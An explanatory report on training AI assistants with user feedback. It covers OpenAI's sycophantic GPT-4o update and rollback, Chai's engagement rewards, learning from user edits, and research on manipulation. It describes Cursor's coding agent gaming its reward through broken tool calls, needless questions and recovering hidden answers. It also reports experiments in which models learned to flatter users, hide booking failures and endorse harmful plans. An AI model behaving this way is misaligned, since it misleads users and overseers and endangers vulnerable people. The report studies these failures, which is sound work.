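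HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's post-mortem also records that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had already developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

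OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and began the release on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports of more serious cases, in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and told another that he was a messenger from God. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

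By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Meta's aggressive version steered users toward ending conversations, while HH steered them toward continuing. Meta had trained on a reaction that people often give when they are leaving. OpenAI had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then picked a candidate that did well on return visits, among other measures. Meta's evidence is strong enough to show that its model learned exactly what the company counted. The same may have happened with HH, but OpenAI has not published the data that would show where its eagerness came from.

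### Two accounts of the cause

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI was more cautious. Its early assessment was that each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

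An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose a frank answer normally scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes cuts this lead by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.1 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead, and reinforcement learning begins to favour it. Testing each change separately would have missed the problem if the tests recorded only which answer scored higher.

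Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that on the Monday after the release, OpenAI's teams examined how they had made HH and reached a blunter conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A Georgetown Law brief quotes a Reddit comment by Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" in its use of feedback, which is closer to this view than to the official one. The brief also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The system message is unlikely to be the whole explanation because, as Interconnects noted at the time, the update also changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

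In both accounts, users in the A/B tests liked the model, people whose job was to judge its behaviour had doubts, and managers prioritised the user data. In both, user approval also contributed to the problem, but OpenAI lists it as one of several changes, while the employees describe it as the main cause.

The two accounts agree less on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both may be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But in the employees' version, the people who made the decision had more evidence than a vague feeling.

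The two accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI said it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify this as GG, a version from late March, and point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained of sycophancy in "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. They report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback thus removed the most extreme version but returned users to one that Altman considered too flattering.

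If GG was already sycophantic, that also affects how to read the A/B test. GG had been ChatGPT's default model for about a month when OpenAI released HH, so many of the people who compared the two had probably grown used to some flattery. This may have made them like HH more, or tire of flattery sooner. Neither account covers this, and nobody has published the ratings broken down by how much each person had used GG.

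Neither account proves that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy. The direct test would be to retrain the model without that reward, keep everything else the same, and measure the difference. Meta did the equivalent with its three weights. OpenAI has not published such a test, nor has it disclosed the weight of the thumbs reward, the number of ratings or the size of the A/B results. The thumbs reward is a plausible contributor, and OpenAI's own staff support that explanation, but nobody outside the company can say how large its effect was. The cause of the higher return rate is also unclear. People may have come back to HH for the flattery, for its memory or because it was better at their work.

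The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The reports are serious but are weak evidence about the thumbs reward, because HH was in general use for only about four days and the Times described trouble throughout the spring and summer.

### What OpenAI changed

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' judgement and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, try out some models with volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises address the decision to release HH more directly than its training. OpenAI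 had said about training in its first statement that it was revising how it used feedback in order to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for, but still paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. A few days earlier, Georgetown Law had observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

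According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published with the model that August, the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

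This improves on April, when OpenAI had no such test. The live figures are particularly useful because they count a behaviour and do not depend on whether users liked it. But OpenAI trained the model to do well on one sycophancy score and then judged it by a sycophancy score, without saying how different the two scores were. If the scoring method overlooks subtle flattery, both the training and the test could miss it. OpenAI also trains GPT-5's router, which decides which model should answer a message, partly on how often users switch models and which answers they prefer.

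Some users disliked the new model because they found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. This shows that OpenAI was again under pressure to please the people who had missed the old model, but not that it weakened its protections against sycophancy.

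In the same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) extended the company's tests to closely related problems by introducing measures of emotional reliance and responses to mental distress. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these areas by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI's system cards from 2026 give less information about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update of ChatGPT's default models, has sections on mental health, emotional reliance and factual errors but none on sycophancy. The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), describes the model as offering a correction when "simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but gives no measurement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has headings for safety, health,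 factual errors and alignment but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run the tests internally, but outsiders cannot use these cards to compare the newer models with the GPT-5 figures.

The August update also produced the kind of conflict between tests that the 2025 promises were meant to cover. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments and released the model while promising to monitor the difference. This case differs from the release of HH. The simulations are deliberately hard, the new model still did better than the version from May, and the online experiments measured bad responses, whereas the tests of HH had measured approval. Still, in both cases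 OpenAI released a model when its live results were more reassuring than those of another test.

OpenAI has also used feedback in a way that carries less risk of rewarding flattery. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gathered conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, had the new model answer them, and measured how often it was wrong. The later cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra include the same kind of test, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). In the GPT-5.6 version, users' complaints determine which questions the model is asked, and an automated grader with web access checks its answers against outside sources, so flattery doesn't improve the model's score.

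It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings as a training reward. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 list information that users provide as one source of training data, without distinguishing ratings from conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI refers only to "diverse datasets" and reinforcement learning, and does not list the rewards.

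## Are return visits and user edits better signals than ratings?

After withdrawing its April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure. Behaviour seems a natural substitute for ratings because returning the next day or rewriting a paragraph takes effort, and users do both for their own benefit rather than to give the company an opinion. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) argues that users' edits should be reasonably good because users have a stake in solving their own problem.

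A user who makes an effort is more likely to be serious, but the company still has to guess why the user acted. Guessing is harder with a return visit than with an edit, though even an edit reveals little about the words the user left alone.

### Why people come back

Companies usually measure retention as the share of new users who are active on some later day, often the thirtieth. Measuring thirty-day retention for a new model takes a month, and the company has to keep the same users on that model throughout.

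Tracking whether people return gives one yes-or-no result for each person. If someone asked 60 questions during the month and came back, that result applies to all 60 answers. If training gave every answer equal credit, the differences between answers wouldn't simply average out over many users. Heavy users account for more of the answers and are also more likely to return, so training would reward whatever they happen to ask for.

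Experiments can compare whole models more easily than single answers. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users that each group needs:

n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the usual return rate and δ is the difference that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. If 40% of users normally return, groups of 10,000 can detect a difference of about two percentage points. If one kind of answer changed the return rate by a tenth of a percentage point, detecting the change would take about 3.8 million users in each group.

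Even a well-measured increase in return visits can have several explanations. One person returns because the assistant fixed a bug, another out of habit, and a third because he no longer feels able to write a difficult message alone. All three look the same in a table of daily active users. A very good answer can also reduce return visits, for example by settling a tax question for the year. Meta's correlation between hearts and retention has this problem, as do the daily return rates that OpenAI counted in favour of HH.

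### Chai's engagement experiment

An early public test of engagement as a reward came from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to raise retention but found it too slow and expensive to use as a label. They instead used two quicker signals: whether the conversation continued after a reply, and whether the user kept the reply rather than pressing a button to regenerate it.

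The researchers trained small reward models to predict these events. The chatbot, a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J tuned on novels, wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights didn't change. Over 30 days, the researchers compared separate groups of new users whose chatbots used a reward model with a group whose chatbot didn't.

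| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that to about 13%. The paper is visibly a draft, with a few results still written as "X%", but its results are stronger evidence than Meta's correlation because the company chose which users got which system.

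However, the reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Chai normally ran a 30-day retention test only when a reward model beat the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, Chai might never have run the test on a model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% but raised retention about twice as much as the one that lengthened them by 23.6%.

Chai also trained reward models on star ratings. These lengthened conversations by between 1% and 10%, much less than the best behavioural labels did. The comparison is unfair to ratings because conversation length is itself a behaviour, and using a reward model that predicts whether the conversation will continue optimises for length almost directly. Irvine and colleagues report no retention test for the star ratings. The reward models also had little to learn from the ratings, since 84% of rated messages had the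 maximum of four stars.

Another of Chai's tests shows that user behaviour can depend on things other than the answer. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds shortened them by 6%. A reward based on conversation length would therefore give a chatbot lower scores when its server was slow, even if its replies were no worse.

In a follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), the company acknowledged that retention may not match "the metrics that are of true interest" and turned to the average time each visiting user spent in the app. Time spent is quicker to measure, but it is no better than retention at distinguishing enjoyment from dependence.

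### Three ways to learn from an edit

Suppose an assistant drafts "Hope you are well! The meeting is now on Thursday." and the user changes it to "The meeting is now on Friday." A company can train on the correction in three ways.

It can treat the final text as a demonstration and train the model to write that text in reply to the original request. It can treat the two versions as a pair in which the user preferred the second. Or it can turn the amount of editing into a penalty, usually the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get from the draft to the final text. Here the user deleted four words and replaced one, so the penalty is five, or 0.5 when divided by the ten words of the draft. Deleting the greeting accounts for four fifths of this penalty, although only the wrong day would have made anyone miss the meeting.

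The methods also differ in what they do with a draft that the user didn't touch.

| Method | Effect of an edited draft | Effect of an untouched draft |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The model imitates the final text | The model imitates its own text |
| Preferred pair | The model favours the final text over the draft | None, because the two texts are identical |
| Cost | The model avoids drafts that need many changes | The draft counts as perfect |

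An early method used edits without training the model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework, PRELUDE, and an algorithm for it, CIPHER. After a substantial edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference behind it, such as "bullet points, brief". It stores the description with the document and adds it to the prompt when a similar document comes up. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER treats the preference it used as correct and keeps it.

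In tests on 200 summaries and 200 emails, CIPHER required less editing than the rival methods. Its descriptions also make an audit easier, because a user can read them and correct any that are wrong. But the tests used GPT-4 in place of real users and gave it a list of preferences for each type of document. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to edit, it changed even drafts that already met every preference, so they had to ask it first whether a draft needed editing. Real users tend to leave faults uncorrected.

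Misra and colleagues then worked out when fine-tuning on edits should succeed. Their main assumption is a "balance equation":

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

On the left, q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who asked for x and received y changes it to y′, and the other term is the probability of the reverse change. On the right, π* is the probability that an ideal policy would write each text. If that policy would write a terse reply twice as often as a padded one, users should change padded replies into terse ones at twice the rate of the reverse. For example, they might change 20% of padded replies into terse ones and 10% of terse replies into padded ones.

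The equation still works if users skip all kinds of edits equally often. If they skip half, the rates fall from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%, and the ratio stays the same. But trimming a long reply is tedious, so users may skip those edits more often. If they skip half of those and none of the others, both rates are 10%. With equal numbers of padded and terse drafts, the pairs would then show no preference for terseness. Thumbs ratings have the same propensity problem.

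The researchers' mathematics also predicts that demonstrations work well when users fix nearly everything in a draft and badly when they fix only part of it. Pairs should be more robust, since a partly improved text is still better than the original. The team tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a larger model, Qwen 3, as the editor. A thorough editor applied every preference on a hidden list, while a partial editor applied only some. The table shows how much editing new drafts needed on average, always measured with the thorough editor, so lower numbers are better.

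| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

With partial edits, training on demonstrations hardly helped with summaries, as predicted. Training on pairs was more erratic. It did best on emails, but on summaries with thorough edits it left the model worse than no training. Combining the two losses worked very well for summaries but poorly for emails with partial edits. Choosing among the trained models by how much editing each one's output needed was rarely the best option, but it avoided the worst failures. The researchers analysed the cost method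 mathematically but didn't run it because it was hard to implement.

The ranking was similar when a different language model did the editing at test time. But no person edited anything in these experiments. Unlike a simulated editor, people sometimes leave a clumsy sentence alone because they are short of time or think it is good enough.

### Cursor's coding agent

The most detailed public account of training on real users' edits comes from Cursor, and it concerns a coding agent rather than a general chat assistant. The agent, Composer, can read and change software developers' files and run commands for them. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026.

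Cursor began with Tab, its autocomplete feature, which suggests a change that the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

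0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If developers made the same number of requests, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the benefit came from interrupting people less.

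Acceptance depends on more than the quality of the code. Cursor found that junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. The acceptance rate could therefore change with the mix of users, even if the model stayed the same. It also depends on how rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of the Tab system, counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading it.

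GitHub, whose Copilot is a similar tool, found that optimising for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company also measured how many accepted characters stayed in the code. Cursor uses a comparable measure for its agent, which Heule and Katz call the Keep Rate in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the developer's replies. It counts moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting in an error report as a sign of failure.

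*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains Composer in a continuous cycle. The company releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for serious regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, whereas a company that trained on day-30 retention would wait 30 days, or about 144 cycles. The short cycle also keeps the data "on-policy", meaning that the feedback concerns the same version of the model that the company is updating.

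In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. Both improvements are small, and the post doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to last to count. The new version also responded 10.3% faster. Chai's experiment with delays suggests that speed alone can change how users behave, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor didn't compare this training with training on thumbs ratings, so the results show that behavioural feedback can improve a coding agent but not that it works better than ratings.

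### Two exploits and their repair

Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to open a file or run a command. Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

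The incentive resembles the one in Tab. If success earns 1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so an action that earns 0 is better. Tab's designers deliberately gave silence a reward of 0 to prevent bad suggestions, but in Composer a data-cleaning rule accidentally had the same effect by discarding broken calls. Training made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely and shifted part of that probability to broken calls, which it never penalised. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

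The second exploit was harder to recognise because it involved asking users clarifying questions, which is often desirable because some requests are ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but it hasn't published the new formula.

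A measure like the Keep Rate could have made this exploit look like progress. Suppose an agent receives 60 easy requests, where 90% of its edits last, and 40 hard ones, where half do. If it attempts all 100, it produces 74 lasting edits, a rate of 74%. If it asks questions instead of attempting the hard ones, it produces only 54 lasting edits, but the rate rises to 90%. An auditor who sees the rate rise should therefore also check how many edits the agent made and on which tasks.

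### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues admit that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score, because real users have work to finish and will notice if it isn't done. Each exploit therefore helps developers find a flaw to fix.

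This is partly right. If an agent claims to have fixed a program that still crashes, the developer will probably find out within minutes and complain. Cursor's examples give the argument less support. Monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and the post doesn't credit users' complaints. The broken tool calls may have annoyed users, but the pipeline had discarded the examples through which their annoyance would have affected training.

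In simulations too, Cursor found cheating by watching what the model did as well as how it scored. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface it was supposed to work out. Automated monitoring tools found both. During the earlier simulated training described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), staff noticed the model leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments and added rewards to correct such habits.

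Cursor's argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. Jackson and colleagues state this condition themselves when they say that raising such a reward must improve the model, and the exploits arose because the reward didn't meet it. Users are a good check on failures that they can see quickly and have reason to report, but a poor one on hidden security flaws or advice that feels helpful and turns out badly a year later. Software is a favourable case because code often fails visibly, whereas a user who asks a chat assistant whether to leave a job has no such error to report.

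### When the user's text came from a model

Much of a user-edited text is usually still the model's writing. People change a draft when the improvement seems worth the trouble, so a sentence they leave alone may be excellent or merely tolerable. Suppose a user rewrites ten words of a 100-word email and sends it. If the company then trains on the email as a human demonstration, 90% of it is the model's own writing, including any stock phrase the user didn't bother to remove. The next model learns to produce that phrase more reliably, and more users see it.

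Training on pairs reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The words before the first change have the same probability in both versions, so they cancel out. Later words don't cancel exactly even when they are identical, because the probability of each word depends on the words before it.

Code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely, and a flawed function that nobody touches would have a perfect Keep Rate. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, cites earlier work in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written by another coding agent, Claude Code. The study leaves open whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality or whether defects build up over months.

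Users' edits may also reflect a style they picked up from a model. After a year of reading an assistant's emails, someone might add a cheerful opening to a plain draft because he now expects emails to start that way. The company would record this as a deliberate human correction, just as it would if he had always written that way. Only a record of the user's earlier writing or exposure to models could help tell the two cases apart.

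In other cases, another model wrote the correction. A user who dislikes a paragraph may ask a rival assistant for a better one and paste it in. The edit still contains some human judgement, since the user chose the replacement, but training on it teaches the first model to imitate the second. This can also happen within a single product. Heule and Katz describe developers switching models mid-conversation, so one model may rewrite another's code, which lowers the Keep Rate even if the developer had no objection to the original.

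To detect such cases, a company would have to store the original draft, each later version, and whether each new passage was typed, pasted or generated by a tool. The company still couldn't always be sure who wrote a passage, because users may paste text from their own old emails or retype what another assistant wrote.

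## Can training on feedback teach a model to influence the people who give it?

Cursor's agent raised its reward by asking unnecessary questions and by breaking its own tool calls. A chat assistant can also raise its reward by influencing the people whose ratings determine it. They read the answer before they rate it, so the score can rise because the answer is better or because it puts them in a mood to rate it highly.

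Suppose users ask whether to lend money to a friend, and the model's answers vary at random. A few of them include the sentence "You're clearly an excellent judge of people." It makes users feel good, and they rate those answers slightly higher. The reward model learns that such sentences predict approval, and the next update makes them more probable. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting flattery, and without the model having a plan or understanding the user. Training receives only the score, so it rewards a higher-scoring answer whether the score came from better advice or from flattery.

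An answer can influence a rating by playing on a weakness the user already has, such as a liking for praise. It can also mislead users into approving something they would reject if they knew the facts. Or it can change what they like, which would also affect their ratings of later answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a gradual change of this kind "preference laundering", because the system's objectives then appear to be the user's own wishes. The paper presents this as a risk but does not measure it.

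### An idea from recommender systems

This worry is older than chat assistants. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a news site whose software predicts what readers will click. The software can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. They called the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm causes. The shift can happen because some readers leave or because those who stay develop new interests, and only the latter is preference drift.

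In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning method would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A model pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A model may therefore be harmless only because a detail of its training hides the incentive, and an engineer could later change that detail without realising its effect.

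They demonstrated this with a game in which a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In this game, defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Cooperation represents the unwanted behaviour of sacrificing some reward now to make the future easier. The researchers set the program to maximise only its reward in the current round, and with simple training it defected, as expected. They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Copies that happened to cooperate scored better over time and spread, although the reward had not changed.

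In a toy news recommender, the same selection method made the software accurate sooner, but the simulated readers' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed these readers to become more interested in articles similar to those they saw, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change.

A chat company might train each candidate model only on ratings of single answers, which does little to reward building influence over a user across several weeks. If the company then keeps the candidate whose users return most often, as OpenAI partly did with HH, it selects for whatever brings people back. That could include influence that no single rating rewarded.

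### Whose preferences should count?

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped this assumption. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step, and added the state of mind of the person who judges it. The result is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

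M = ⟨ S, Θ, A, T, R_θ ⟩

For a chat assistant, S could be the set of possible conversations so far and A the set of possible answers. Θ is the set of states of mind the user could be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that answer a moves the conversation from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a user in state θ would give that step. An answer can therefore change the user as well as the conversation, and the changed user can score the same answer differently.

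In the main example from Carroll and colleagues' paper, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is zero after two steps and +100 after three, so its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. Bob would want the system never to do this before he is converted, but always to do it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach.

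The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a child who hates piano lessons and grows into an adult who is grateful for them, so the mathematics alone doesn't establish that the original Bob is right. The designer has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | It can pay to turn users into people who are easier to please |
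| Final reward | The user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | The system resists later changes of mind, even good ones |
| Natural shifts | The user as he would have become without the system | The system gives up on helping him do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Often the system can do nothing useful |
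| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Quick forms of influence still pay, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the user that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing passes |

The initial-reward objective can push people away from their starting preferences, even though it looks like the safest choice because it scores outcomes by those preferences and the system gains nothing by changing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he becomes.

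Carroll and colleagues say ordinary feedback comes closest to the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after they have read it and it has already affected them. Under this objective, converting Bob increases the reward even in a single step, because only his judgment after the conversion counts.

The length of time over which training counts rewards also matters. Slow influence is much more likely to be rewarded if a company trains on return visits a month later than if it trains on ratings of single answers. Suppose that getting a user accustomed to praise loses an assistant 5 rating points, then gains it an extra 0.05 per conversation. The gains take 100 conversations to make up for the loss, so only training that counts rewards over a longer period would favour it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind and a change that can't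 be undone. Training over a long enough period will favour the change if the best long-run average score after it is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

Training a system on longer-term outcomes can also help. Clickbait attracts clicks at first but makes readers distrust the site, so a system that counted later clicks would avoid it. Training on either thumbs ratings or return visits therefore still leaves an incentive to influence users, though the two measures favour different kinds of influence.

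*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of choosing one version of the person. The method would compare a user's expected preferences under the deployed system with those under a baseline, then cap both the total difference and the change at each step. However, someone still has to choose the baseline, and it is hard to say how a person's tastes would have developed without assistants he uses every day.

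### A simulation with thumbs-up and thumbs-down

These examples show that an incentive can exist, but not that training would lead a language model to act on it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on the reactions of simulated users.

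In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

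The conversations came from four kinds of use, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Environment | Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of the trip |
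| Action advice | The user wonders whether to try something harmful | The good experience that follows if they try it | To play down the risks so that more users try it |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely did any of this, apart from giving some bad advice in the third environment. The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction said she was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. The researchers found similar behaviour in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

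Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They used a very forceful prompt to get this reasoning, and they warn that such text may not reflect what actually produced the answer. It is therefore poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The researchers call this behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to what people want. The simulated users had fixed instructions, and the model learned to exploit their weaknesses, so the experiment shows how training can reward influence over a rating but doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

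### Harm aimed at two users in a hundred

In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for a failed booking, where nobody can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Users whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful validation, while those described as independent preferred sound advice.

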